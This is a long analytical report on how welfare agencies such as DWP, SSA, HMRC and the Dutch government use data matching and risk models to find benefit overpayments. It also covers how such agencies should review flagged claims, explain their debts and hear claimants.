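Suppose the model refers 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 100 in each are committing fraud. Staff catch all of them, but also wrongly refuse 5% of the honest people in the first group and 15% in the second. In total, they refuse 145 people in the first group and 235 in the second. By DWP's measure, the model is right 14.5% of the time for the first group and 23.5% for the second, although it was actually right 10% of the time for both. If DWP then retrained the model on those outcomes, the model would rate the second group as riskier and refer more of its members.

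If reviewers do not know which cases are controls, they cannot deliberately go easier on them, which makes the comparison between the model and the control sample fairer. But this blinding does not correct a prejudice that reviewers apply to every case. To detect such a prejudice, DWP would need a second group of staff to investigate a sample of both refusals and approvals from scratch, without seeing the first decision.

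### What has happened since

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into claims that the model discriminated by nationality. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that it closed the matter in August, satisfied that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards worked. The evidence the IMA saw is classified. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and reports that DWP went to court to keep details of its data risks secret.

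The IMA's finding about the model's inputs is compatible with the referral ratio of 2.27. A model that doesn't use nationality can still refer one nationality more often if other facts about a claim tend to go with nationality.

DWP sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness on 10 July 2026, which the Public Accounts Committee published in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In October a minister told Parliament that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This is consistent with how the Advances model works, because it refers requests to a decision-maker before payment. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP is also testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

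### Designing a review of overpayments

An official deciding on an advance has to pay or refuse it, usually within a day or so. Deciding on an overpayment takes longer because the official has to reconstruct past entitlement, but it is less urgent as long as the agency keeps paying the claimant in the meantime.

DWP could not copy all of its blinding, because a reviewer has to know that a bank reported £8,000 before asking about it. But an agency could hide the risk score and the computer's proposed debt until the reviewer had recorded what the evidence supported. Control cases would also be more intrusive here, because they would mean requesting months of payslips from people nobody suspected. It would be less intrusive to mix in some old cases whose correct answers the agency already knew.

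Reviewers need fresh evidence before they decide that a claimant was overpaid. In evidence to MPs in December 2025, published by UK Parliament, Schofield, a senior DWP official, said that for most cases data is "only an indication" and a human has to be involved. Earnings in Universal Credit are an exception, because the benefit's rules define earnings by the tax authority's data. For Carer's Allowance and Pension Credit, the same data does not match the legal definition of earnings. No data can prove that two people live together as a couple. Couling, another senior DWP official, recalled visiting claimants decades ago and looking for signs such as a shared salt and pepper pot.

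Claimants should keep receiving their payments while a reviewer checks a flagged claim. Couling told MPs that DWP no longer routinely suspends Universal Credit claims that its AI flags, a change it made after feedback from claimants and politicians, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

Reviewers also need the power to close a case and no reason to avoid using it. DWP has promised £14.6 billion of gross savings from its work on fraud, error and debt by 2030–31. If managers turn a target like this into an expected amount for each reviewer, every closed case will look like a failure. It would help if managers also counted the underpayments that reviewers find, since a reviewer with the whole file open is well placed to notice these as well as overpayments. The National Audit Office reports that DWP underpaid claimants by £1.2 billion in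 2025–26 because of official error, slightly more than it overpaid for the same reason.

Caseload limits only work if the agency also limits the number of flags. Ten reviewers who each have 150 hours a month and need three hours a case can decide 500 cases a month. If the algorithm sends them 1,000, the backlog grows by 500 every month until managers hire more people or shorten the reviews. It is better to send only the 500 strongest flags. Having too few staff for the work can also lead to mistakes. The National Audit Office found that staffing problems contributed to an error in the British tax authority's crackdown on child benefit fraud, although it supported the authority's search for new methods (Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026)).

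A finding of fraud justifies a second reviewer, because the penalty is larger and the evidence of intent is harder to judge. If the first reviewer wrongly finds fraud in ten of 100 innocent cases, and a second reviewer with the same error rate judges those ten independently, only one wrong finding should remain. If the second reviewer instead reads the first one's conclusion and agrees with it nine times in ten, nine remain. The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence before the first one's conclusion. Requiring both reviewers to agree will also miss some real fraud, since two reviewers who each independently recognise 90% of it will together confirm 81%.

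The agency then has to check its reviewers. If it reinvestigated 200 randomly chosen debts and found 20 to be false, it could estimate that about 10% of all its debts were false, give or take four percentage points. It would need a larger sample to compare groups of claimants. Appeals are a poor substitute for these random checks, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those with debts.

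Finally, an agency can automate decisions in the claimant's favour and have staff make any decision against the claimant. DWP already does roughly this with advances. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the computer would clear 9,000 and staff would decide the other 1,000. This protects claimants from automatic debts, but an overpayment that the computer misses can keep growing, and the claimant may face a much larger debt when somebody eventually finds it. The agency would therefore need to check some of the cleared claims too.

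### The case against reviewing everything

The most obvious objection is cost. If a reviewer costs £30 an hour (an invented figure), checking 1,000 flags at three hours each costs £90,000. If 150 of those flags are real overpayments, the agency spends £600 on review for each one. If the average overpayment is £400, the agency loses money even if it finds all 150 and recovers them in full. If 600 of the flags are right, the cost falls to £150 for each overpayment and review pays for itself.

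This comparison leaves out how review protects the other 850 people, who owe nothing. An agency that skipped review and billed all 1,000 people £400 each would collect up to £400,000, including up to £340,000 in false debts. Its accounts would show a success unless it later had to repay the money, as happened in Australia. The calculation is therefore a good reason to drop small overpayments when the evidence is weak, but it doesn't justify pursuing them without review.

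An agency needs to know its average cost of collecting an overpayment to make this choice, because otherwise it cannot tell which debts cost more to collect than they bring in. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits in the United States. Its Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up on Cost-benefit Analysis of Processing Low-dollar Overpayments* returned to earlier recommendations about capturing this average, and examined whether SSA could handle low-value overpayments better.

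Delay is a more serious objection, because requiring contact with a person can shut people out. *Due Process on Hold* studies the Missouri call centre that interviewed applicants for SNAP food benefits. The interview was compulsory, but many applicants could not get through. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and nearly half of all refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that these failures violated due process.

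In the study, Daw, Pache and Zhou use queueing theory to explain how such a backlog grows when people call back. The standard staffing formula for call centres assumes that people who hang up won't call again, but people who need food benefits do. If 32% of calls fail every time and everyone keeps trying, 1,000 applicants will make about 1,470 calls, so the formula recommends too few staff. Missouri had between 200 and 300 staff for all its calls and estimated that it needed more than 400 for interviews alone. The researchers argue that it could get the same improvement with fewer new staff if it also changed the work, for example by shortening calls or asking people to renew their benefits less often.

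These were applications, not overpayments, but a review that depends on speaking to claimants could fail in the same way. If the agency moves staff from the phones to examine thousands of weak flags, more claimants will be unable to explain themselves, and reviewers may wrongly take their silence to mean that they have no evidence. Reducing the number of weak flags would help both the phone staff and the reviewers.

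People are also less consistent than software. Two careful officials can look at the same facts and disagree about whether a couple share a household. Agencies try to make staff consistent with written guidance, but guidance can spread a mistake as widely as a program can. For example, the law on Carer's Allowance let officials average earnings that rose and fell irregularly if this gave a more accurate picture, but from 2015 DWP's guidance did not allow for it. Schofield estimated that this had affected about 26,000 people. To find them, DWP expected to examine up to 200,000 cases over about two years.

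### Writing off, fixing the rules or watching the whole system

An agency could write off overpayments below a certain amount. This would protect people from small false debts without requiring them to contact anyone, and it would free reviewers for larger cases. Some claimants might learn to keep their overpayments just below the limit, so the agency could add together repeated overpayments to the same person. It would also have to apply the limit to the likely debt rather than the discrepancy in the data, since £8,000 of undeclared savings in the earlier example led to an overpayment of only £100 over three months.

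The National Audit Office has accepted a similar trade-off for the benefit system as a whole. It has criticised DWP's accounts for 38 years running because of fraud and error, using a benchmark of 1% of spending. In July 2026 the head of the office wrote that fraud and error could not feasibly be cut below 1% without redesigning the system or adding much more intensive and costly controls, and that the benchmark might have to rise. This argument about priorities does not excuse false debts, which can make an agency's recovery figures look better.

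Better rules can prevent overpayments that even an excellent reviewer would see only after they had happened. Carers who earn more than about £196 a week lose the whole of their Carer's Allowance, so a small mistake about earnings can create a large debt. If the benefit fell gradually instead, the same mistake would create a much smaller debt. DWP has agreed to look at this. It also overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take account of claimants' income from other benefits. It could reduce these overpayments by making better use of its own records.

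The third alternative is to monitor the system instead of relying on individual decisions. *Due Process on Hold* draws on the legal scholar Mashaw, who argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, and that fairness depends on continuous management of accuracy and delay. The Carer's Allowance mistake supports this view, because thousands of separate human decisions did not expose it for about ten years. Monitoring also has weaknesses. DWP could not measure most kinds of discrimination in the Advances model because it lacked the data, and the public cannot examine the evidence that reassured the IMA. Even an accurate estimate that 10% of debts are false does not help the people wrongly charged until somebody identifies which debts are false.

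## What must the reasons for an overpayment decision say?

Claimants can often tell an agency when a debt is false, because they know when they worked, who paid them and whose money is in the account. But they can point out a mistake only if the agency has explained what it thinks happened. If the agency's letter gives only "a change in your circumstances" as the reason for a £400 debt, they don't know what to check.

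### Selection, finding and amount

A claimant who receives a repayment demand may want to know why the agency checked their claim, why it decided they had been overpaid, and how it calculated the amount. In the earlier example of the £8,000 bank account, the agency checked the claim because bank data showed undeclared savings. It found an overpayment because a reviewer established that the money was the claimant's. It calculated the amount by comparing what it had paid each month with what it should have paid.

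A good explanation of one of these does not show that the others are sound. An agency might select people for a discriminatory reason and still correctly find that some of them had not declared income. Robodebt started from real differences between two sets of records, but it produced false debts because both the finding and the amount depended on averaging income.

When an agency decides that someone was overpaid, the law usually requires it to give the facts and rules behind the finding and the amount owed, although many agencies do this badly. The general duty to give reasons rarely applies to selecting a claim for review, because selection does not normally change anyone's entitlement, and agencies often keep their selection criteria secret.

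A risk score is easier to keep secret than a data match. If a data match turns up £8,000, a reviewer has to mention the money to ask whose it is, which reveals why the agency looked at the claim. With a risk score, the agency can explain the debt in full without disclosing what made the claim look suspicious.

### The duty to give reasons

Most European legal systems already require officials to explain decisions that affect people's rights. *What's in the Box?* (2021), a chapter by two legal scholars and a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, compares these rules. In Denmark, the explanation must be truthful, cover the whole decision and relate to the circumstances of the case, though officials may use standard wording. German agencies must give the essential facts and legal grounds in any written decision. France has similar rules for many decisions. Britain has no general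 duty, but specific statutes require reasons for most of the decisions that people challenge in court. Officials generally have to explain more when a decision affects someone's life more or when they had more discretion.

The oldest purpose of the duty to give reasons is to let people contest a decision. A claimant who learns that the agency counted £500 of earnings in March can compare that figure with a payslip. Reasons also let a judge test the agency's account against the evidence and the law instead of guessing what the official was thinking.

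The duty to give reasons also disciplines officials, because writing down the evidence for a conclusion can reveal that there isn't any. If the Australian department had had to state its evidence for each fortnight's earnings, it would have had to admit in thousands of Robodebt letters that it had none. Reasons may also make a decision seem fairer to the person who receives it, but that is a question for experiments, and a wrong decision can come with a persuasive explanation.

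### A right to an explanation of automated decisions

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes solely automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), explained what this phrase requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated CK a poor risk. The firm told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. The score it disclosed suggested that CK's credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

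The court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. Without one, they could not properly use their rights to give their own view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because few people could understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

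For a benefits risk score, such an explanation might be: "The system rated your claim as high risk mainly because your rent rose by 40% while your earnings fell. If your rent had stayed the same, the system would not have referred your claim." A claimant who reads this knows to send the new tenancy agreement. A list of 60 variables and their weights would be more complete but much less useful.

If an organisation believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person asking for the explanation may see. The judgment rules out laws like Austria's, which generally denied access if it would put a trade secret at risk.

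The ruling has limits for benefit claimants. The right to an explanation of the logic is only certain where the decision is solely automated, so an agency whose staff actually decide each case may not owe one. Under the SCHUFA judgment, however, a score that staff follow closely can itself count as an automated decision. National law can also restrict the GDPR's rights of access where this is necessary and proportionate. But the right to a copy of one's data applies whether or not the decision was automated, and a copy may be enough to show that the agency has matched a claimant to somebody else's bank account.

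Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further in one respect, by letting people demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision significantly harms them and an organisation made it "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, which would include a reviewer's decision that relied on such a system's risk score. Simple data matching would usually fall outside this right because it does not meet the Act's definition of AI.

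It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the EU kept this as the Act's general start date when it postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing the postponed requirements, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives December 2027 as the start date for those systems. An agency could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until then.

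### Do automated decisions need a new kind of explanation?

*What's in the Box?* argues that the reasons for a decision need not explain the mathematics inside an algorithm. Its main example is a parent in Denmark who asks for compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the municipality refuses because the illness is not "serious" under the law, it must explain what counts as serious and why this child's illness does not qualify. Nobody expects it to describe the caseworker's brain activity, education or training. On this view, the algorithm's mathematics is just as irrelevant, because it does not connect the facts of the case to the law. The parent needs a legal justification, which a full account of what caused the decision might not contain.

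This approach has the advantage that an agency cannot excuse a poor explanation by saying its software is complicated. The agency must meet the standard that applied to its staff, or not use the software. The argument is persuasive when applied to the finding and the amount of an overpayment. If a claimant reported earning £300 and the payslip shows £500, the reason for the debt is the same whether a person or a computer did the subtraction.

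To keep machine-drafted decisions up to this standard, the chapter proposes an "administrative Turing test". A caseworker and a computer each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official chooses the more convincing draft without knowing which one the computer wrote. The final decision then becomes training material for the computer. The test would help to detect vague or badly reasoned drafts, but not necessarily false ones. If the caseworker and the computer both calculated a false debt from averaged income, the official might choose the more convincing draft without noticing the error.

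*Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article about EU bodies that use AI, concludes that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear, and that neither EU data protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps. The Dutch Council of State, advising its government, objected that an official who uses a self-learning system does not understand why it has found a link, so an authority that relies on the system even partly cannot properly justify its own actions.

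Defenders of the existing standard could reply that the official should find independent evidence and give that as the reason. This works if the evidence really is the reason. But a reviewer who upholds a flag because the score was high can search the file afterwards for something that sounds like a justification. People also do this without computers, and a rule like Denmark's requirement of truthfulness forbids it. However, claimants cannot detect it if they haven't been told that there was a score. This is a good argument for adding at least the algorithm's role to the traditional explanation.

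The reasons given to individual claimants also cannot reveal unfair selection. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, including 50 who were overpaid. The agency randomly checks 400 people in the first group and 100 in the second, so it expects to find 20 overpayments in the first and five in the second. All 25 people could receive accurate, detailed reasons for their debts without being able to tell from them that the agency was four times as likely to check members of the first group. Only figures for the whole system would show this, so agencies owe some explanations to auditors and the public as well as to each claimant.

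### SyRI and its secret risk indicators

The leading case on secret selection criteria is about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. In each project, public bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority chose a risk model with the social affairs ministry and sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced names with codes, combined the data and applied the model. It then restored the names of the people who looked suspicious and sent their details to the ministry for further analysis, which resulted in a risk report marking someone as worth investigating.

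The government told the court that the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and treated anyone above a fixed cut-off as a potential hit. Its examples of indicators included a bank balance that had grown very quickly within a year, and several garages and vehicles in one person's name. But the government kept the actual indicators, the algorithm and the ministry's method of analysis secret.

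The government did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. People could find out by asking to see the register, where reports could stay for two years, but they had little reason to ask. Someone whose balance had grown because of a compensation payment could easily have explained the balance if they had known that they had received points for it.

Civil society groups and a trade union sued, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion, but they found the legislation too opaque to strike a fair balance. The government said that SyRI used only a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. They found it hard to see how anyone could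 defend themselves against a risk report. They also saw a risk that the system linked people to fraud because of poverty or an immigration background, particularly as the government had used it only in what it called problem districts.

A SyRI report only flagged a person, and officials had to investigate before making a decision with legal consequences. The government relied on this in its defence, but the court still found that a report had a significant effect on the person's private life. An agency therefore cannot assume that flagging someone is harmless because staff will decide later.

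The judgment does not require agencies to publish every indicator. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say its immediate effects are limited because it depended on the circumstances of the case. The court also objected to the amount of data SyRI could use, which covered 17 broad categories. It left open whether other legal safeguards could have made up for the secrecy.

### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

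The Dutch government defended its secrecy by arguing that people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid them. It also refused to give the information to parliament because it feared the information would become public.

It is reasonable to worry that disclosing some details would help fraudsters. If an agency announced that it ignored undeclared bank accounts containing less than £7,000, a dishonest claimant could keep £6,900 in each of several accounts. Exact thresholds are therefore more useful to fraudsters than a general description of the checks. Disclosure is also riskier for facts that people can easily change, such as how much money is in each account, than for facts they cannot change, such as their age.

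The argument is much weaker for general information about what an agency checks. Britain has already disclosed, in an Act of Parliament, that banks will search for accounts that appear to break the benefit rules. Some claimants may respond by hiding money elsewhere, but others will start reporting their savings correctly, as the agency wants.

Secrecy also becomes harder to justify as a case progresses. A reviewer investigating a claimant's bank account has to ask the claimant about it, and saying which record prompted the check reveals little to anyone else. By the time the agency demands money, the claimant needs to know the income, dates and calculation it used. Agencies can't justify withholding these details by citing the risk of fraud, because they don't reveal how a risk model selects cases.

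Judges and regulators can see an indicator even if claimants should not. Under the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court or regulator sees the disputed information and decides how much to release. That procedure was designed for trade secrets and other people's data. An agency withholding information to prevent fraud would need a different legal basis, but it could use a similar procedure. The drawback is that claimants must trust a check they cannot examine, as they already must with DWP's Advances model.

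### What American claimants receive

The United States has detailed rules on overpayment notices, and recent audits show how often the government breaks them. The Social Security Administration (SSA) must notify a person before it recovers an overpayment of retirement, survivors' or disability benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Overpayments* (2024) lists the contents of these notices as why the overpayment happened, how much it was, how to repay it, and the rights to appeal and to ask for a waiver. The list does not include why SSA looked at the case.

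People who do not understand a notice can ask SSA for an explanation, and SSA's policy is to delay recovery until it has dealt with the request. This right is valuable because people do not have to start repaying a debt while they find out whether it is correct.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance Overpayment Notices* (2026), an audit published in September, tested how well this works. SSA had issued notices that complied with its policy for 54% of the overpayments the auditors reviewed, and had failed to do so for the other 46%. The most common faults were:

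- leaving out required information about how and when the overpayment happened
- leaving out the right to ask for reconsideration or a waiver
- giving the wrong amount or reason
- including statements that contradicted each other

The auditors also looked at overpayments that staff had marked as having a request for an explanation, and found that SSA had mishandled 63% of them. In some cases, SSA sent a deficient explanation or failed to document the request. In others, staff had used the marker for people who had contacted SSA about something else. The 63% is therefore not the share of people who asked for an explanation and got a poor one. The 46% measures compliance with policy, so it does not show how many of the debts were wrong. SSA agreed to all six of the auditors' recommendations.

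An earlier audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Processing Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance Overpayments* (2025), shows how these faults can affect individuals. In a random sample of 200 overpayments of more than $1,000, the auditors found 28 for which SSA had sent a notice without a breakdown of the debt. For another eight, they found no evidence that SSA had sent a notice. For nine more, SSA had written to survivors about money owed by someone who had died, although its systems showed that the bank had already returned the money. One family paid it again, and SSA eventually refunded the payment.

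In one of the 200 cases, SSA's computer made the same mistake as Robodebt when it spread a beneficiary's 2021 earnings across the whole year, including months without work. An employee had already correctly recorded when the person worked and decided that they were entitled to that year's benefits, but the system still created a debt of $4,639. The beneficiary did not appeal, and SSA withheld benefits to recover money the person did not owe. A list of the earnings counted in each month would have given the beneficiary a good chance of spotting the mistake.

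But staff also made serious mistakes. An employee processed a disability claim incorrectly, which led the system to record a false overpayment of $104,189, and SSA withheld $61,000 that it owed the beneficiary. SSA deleted the debt within weeks after the beneficiary requested reconsideration. In three other cases employees miscalculated the amount, and the auditors could not find out why. Having a person in the process therefore does not ensure that the reasons are accurate or complete. In 2019 the inspector general recommended that SSA ensure that all its notices contained the required wording about people's rights, but seven years later leaving out those rights was still among the most common faults.

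Getting an explanation can also take a long time. In 17 of the 200 cases, people had waited between six and 31 months for a decision on a request for an explanation, reconsideration or waiver, or were still waiting.

### The same notice written twice

Suppose that an invented benefit pays £600 a month, less 50p for every £1 earned above £200. A claimant reports earning £300 a month and so receives £550. The agency later decides that the claimant has been overpaid. A generic notice might read:

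> We have reviewed your claim using information from other organisations. Your circumstances were different from those you reported, and we paid you £180 too much. You must repay this money. If you disagree, you can ask us to look at the decision again.

Individualised reasons for the same debt use the claimant's own facts, periods and amounts:

> We paid you £180 too much in March and April 2026. We paid you the right amount in May. We checked your claim because tax records showed £1,320 in pay over these three months, and you had reported £900. We then asked your employer, Hill Street Bakery, for your payslips. Your benefit is £600 a month, less 50p for every £1 you earn above £200. You reported earning £300 each month, so we paid you £550 each month. Your March payslip shows £500, so we should have taken off £150 and paid you £450. We paid you £100 too much that month. Your April payslip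 shows £520, but you told us that £60 of this was a refund of travel costs, and your receipts confirm this. We therefore counted £460, and should have taken off £130 and paid you £470. We paid you £80 too much that month. Your May payslip shows £300, as you reported. We found no evidence that you meant to mislead us, so we are not adding a penalty. A computer compared the tax records with your claim, but A. Morgan, a benefits officer, made this decision on 16 June after reading your payslips, letter and receipts. If any of this is wrong, you can phone us, write to us or reply online by 16 July. You can also ask for copies of the payslips. We will not collect any money until we have answered you. If the figures are right but you cannot afford to repay, you can ask us to reduce the payments or cancel the debt.

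The travel costs show the difference between the two versions. If the agency had ignored the claimant's letter, it would have counted all £520 in April and demanded £210. Only the total would have changed in the generic notice, so the claimant could not have known that the agency had overlooked the receipts. The other details help the claimant find other mistakes.

| Added detail | What the claimant can check |
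|---|---|
| Why the agency looked | Whether the tax record is theirs, and whether its total is right |
| Months | Whether they were working and claiming at the time |
| Income and its source | Whether each figure matches their payslips, and whether the agency counted anything twice |
| Rule | Whether it applies to them, or whether they qualify for an exception |
| Arithmetic | Whether the sums are right, and whether the agency subtracted what it should have paid from what it did pay |
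| Evidence considered | Whether the agency read what they sent, and what is still missing |
| Finding on intent | Whether the agency is accusing them of fraud |
| Who decided, and the computer's role | Whether somebody examined the evidence, and whom to ask about it |
| How to dispute the debt | How long they have, and whether they must pay in the meantime |

The individualised notice is longer, and for a case covering two years it could run to many pages. To keep it easy to follow without hiding the calculation, an agency could put the total, the main reason and the deadline on the first page and the monthly figures on a separate sheet.

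Such notices need not take much staff time to write. An agency needs the months, the income and the rule to calculate the debt properly, so a computer can copy most of them into a template. The sentence about the receipts is harder to automate honestly, because a template could tell every claimant that the agency had considered all their evidence, even claimants whose letters nobody had opened.

Even a truthful and detailed notice works only if the claimant can read it, still has the records to check it, and replies. Few people in Robodebt could have checked a fortnightly breakdown of their earnings against payslips from five years earlier. Good reasons help claimants find mistakes, but the agency must still establish the facts before it demands the money.

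## How should claimants be contacted and heard before a debt is set?

Claimants often have the information that shows a flag is wrong, so an agency that asks them badly will issue more false debts. DWP is checking millions of Universal Credit claims by asking claimants for evidence. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, was harsher in 2025, when it stopped child benefit for thousands of families before asking them questions.

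### How a Targeted Case Review works

DWP began Targeted Case Reviews in 2022 to find incorrect Universal Credit claims. A DWP intelligence team called IRIS chooses the claims using data matching and automation, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. DWP then contacts the claimant through their online account, asks for documents that confirm their details and arranges a phone call, according to Money Wellness' *Millions of universal credit claims to be reviewed* (2024). If the reviewer decides that the claimant has received too much, DWP recovers the money and may also consider a penalty or prosecution.

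DWP reviewed about 25,000 claims in the first year and more than a million by March 2025. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time reviewers, some employed by the outsourcing company TP, formerly Teleperformance. CPAG reported a plan for around eight million reviews in total. The government has since extended the programme to 2031 and added similar reviews of Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025).

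Most of the people reviewed have done nothing wrong. The National Audit Office reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, while DWP had expected 24%. At the 20% rate, about 6.4 million of eight million reviews would be of correct claims. The official estimate for all Universal Credit claims is similar (21%), so DWP might have found about as many errors by choosing claims at random. The comparison is rough because the years differ, the official estimate counts very small errors, and the reviewers may have missed some errors.

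DWP defends the programme partly as a protection for claimants, since overpayments can push people into debt. This argument has some force, because an unnoticed overpayment keeps growing. DWP also says the reviews have stopped more than £1 billion of incorrect payments and will save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

The National Audit Office puts the savings achieved by March 2025 at £581 million, much lower than DWP's figure of £1 billion. DWP calls its figure "expected" savings, so that figure probably includes overpayments that would have happened later. CPAG lists budgets totalling £443 million for the same three years, so DWP had saved about £1.30 for every pound budgeted. The return should improve over time, because correcting an award can prevent overpayments for years. But the calculation leaves out the time claimants spend on reviews and the worry reviews cause them.

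DWP is testing a machine-learning model to help choose claims for these reviews, IBTimes UK reported in November 2026. If the model improves selection, it could help claimants as well as DWP, because fewer people with correct claims would be reviewed. At the current rate of 20%, reviewers have to examine 5,000 claims to find 1,000 incorrect ones, and the other 4,000 are correct. If a model doubled the rate to 40%, they would examine 2,500 claims, of which 1,500 would be correct. But researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some groups, and the average improvement would not show this.

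The test does not contradict the minister's October answer to the UK Parliament about AI and fraud referrals, because DWP describes Targeted Case Reviews as accuracy checks, not fraud investigations. The difference may matter little to claimants, who can be asked for personal records and end up with a debt either way.

### What to ask for, and how

The first message should tell the claimant what the agency wants to know and why. "Is this account yours, and whose money is in it?" is much easier to answer than a request to prove that the whole claim is correct. The name of the process also matters. In *DWP seeking insight into targeted case reviews*, a post on the advisers' forum rightsnet, Daphne relays DWP's explanation that claimants know the process as the "Universal Credit Claim Review". Someone who searches for that name could miss advice published under the official name, "targeted case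 review", and might reasonably wonder whether an unexpected request for bank records is a scam.

A general request for several months of bank statements may help a reviewer find errors that nobody suspected, including underpayments. But bank statements reveal what people buy, where they go and whom they pay. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Q for Judicial Review* (2026) lists a case in which a claimant without a lawyer challenges DWP's demand for unredacted transaction data in a routine review. The claimant also argues that DWP broke its own procedures, suspended the payments and threatened to close the claim. The court scheduled a hearing for August 2026.

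One compromise is to let claimants hide purchases that cannot affect their benefit, but not balances, income or large transfers. A reviewer with a specific reason could ask about a hidden entry. This would take longer than reading a complete statement, and a dishonest claimant might hide something relevant, so it suits a routine check better than a case with strong evidence of fraud.

An online message is quick, and the agency can record whether anyone has opened it. If nobody has after a week, the agency has learned nothing about the claim and should try a letter, text message or phone call, which Michigan's agency failed to do. Relying on online messages could be especially risky for Pension Credit reviews, because some older claimants do not use the internet.

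### Enough time and help to answer

In Universal Credit, regulations from 2013 normally give claimants at least 14 days to supply evidence DWP needs to reconsider an award. They can have longer if they show they need it, or they can satisfy DWP that the evidence does not exist or they cannot get it. Two weeks is enough to photograph a recent payslip but may be far too short to get records from a former employer or a bank abroad, so the deadline should depend on the document. Big Issue quotes Clarke, of the anti-poverty charity Turn2us, as worrying about the pressure on claimants to respond quickly to investigators.

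Agencies also cause delays. CPAG found that DWP does not record how long it takes to contact claimants whose cases are under review. Without that figure, managers cannot tell whether a case is slow because the claimant has not replied or because DWP has not contacted them.

Some people cannot answer without help. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes "Jane", a 64-year-old who had told DWP about a past suicide attempt. A review that began in August 2024 lasted almost a year and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000 over income from a lodger and the service charges on her flat. The Independent Case Examiner, who handles complaints about DWP, later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about those charges.

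DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it began another review of Jane's claim less than three months after the last. It apologised, then restarted that review in March 2026 even though her doctor had warned about her mental health. The review ended on 20 May, and DWP opened a third on 12 November, again too soon. It had also ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team. The examiner upheld a second complaint and recommended a £100 payment, and DWP told Jane it would not review her claim again.

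This is one person's experience, and much of the account is her own, but DWP accepted the examiner's findings. DWP could have prevented the mistakes without sophisticated judgement, by having a computer block a new review until six months had passed and by adding a note to the file so that Jane's requests went to the right team.

There is little independent research on how common such problems are. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of Targeted Case Reviews, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through one. They argue that the claimants' experiences raise serious questions about how DWP can keep the process fair. So few interviews can reveal faults in a procedure but not how common they are. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes a larger two-year project with the Administrative Fairness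 Lab at York Law School. The project's report, *Millions Reviewed*, came out in September 2026. The project also produced a video and a guide that advisers can share with claimants.

Hearing from claimants can expose legal mistakes as well as factual ones. CPAG's *You reap what you code* examined about 2,500 cases from the charity's monitoring system and interviewed 28 Universal Credit claimants and 13 advisers. It identified four reasons why DWP's decisions had departed from the law. Cases that reach a charity are more likely than most to have gone wrong, so the study does not measure how often DWP's decisions are wrong overall. But it shows why a reviewer should let claimants dispute the rule DWP applied as well as the facts.

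### When HMRC stopped payments before asking

Families generally lose child benefit if they move abroad, and many do not report the move. To find them, the Home Office compared airline data with HMRC's list of claimants and passed on the names of people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The data recorded intended journeys, so they included bookings that the passengers never used, as reported in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

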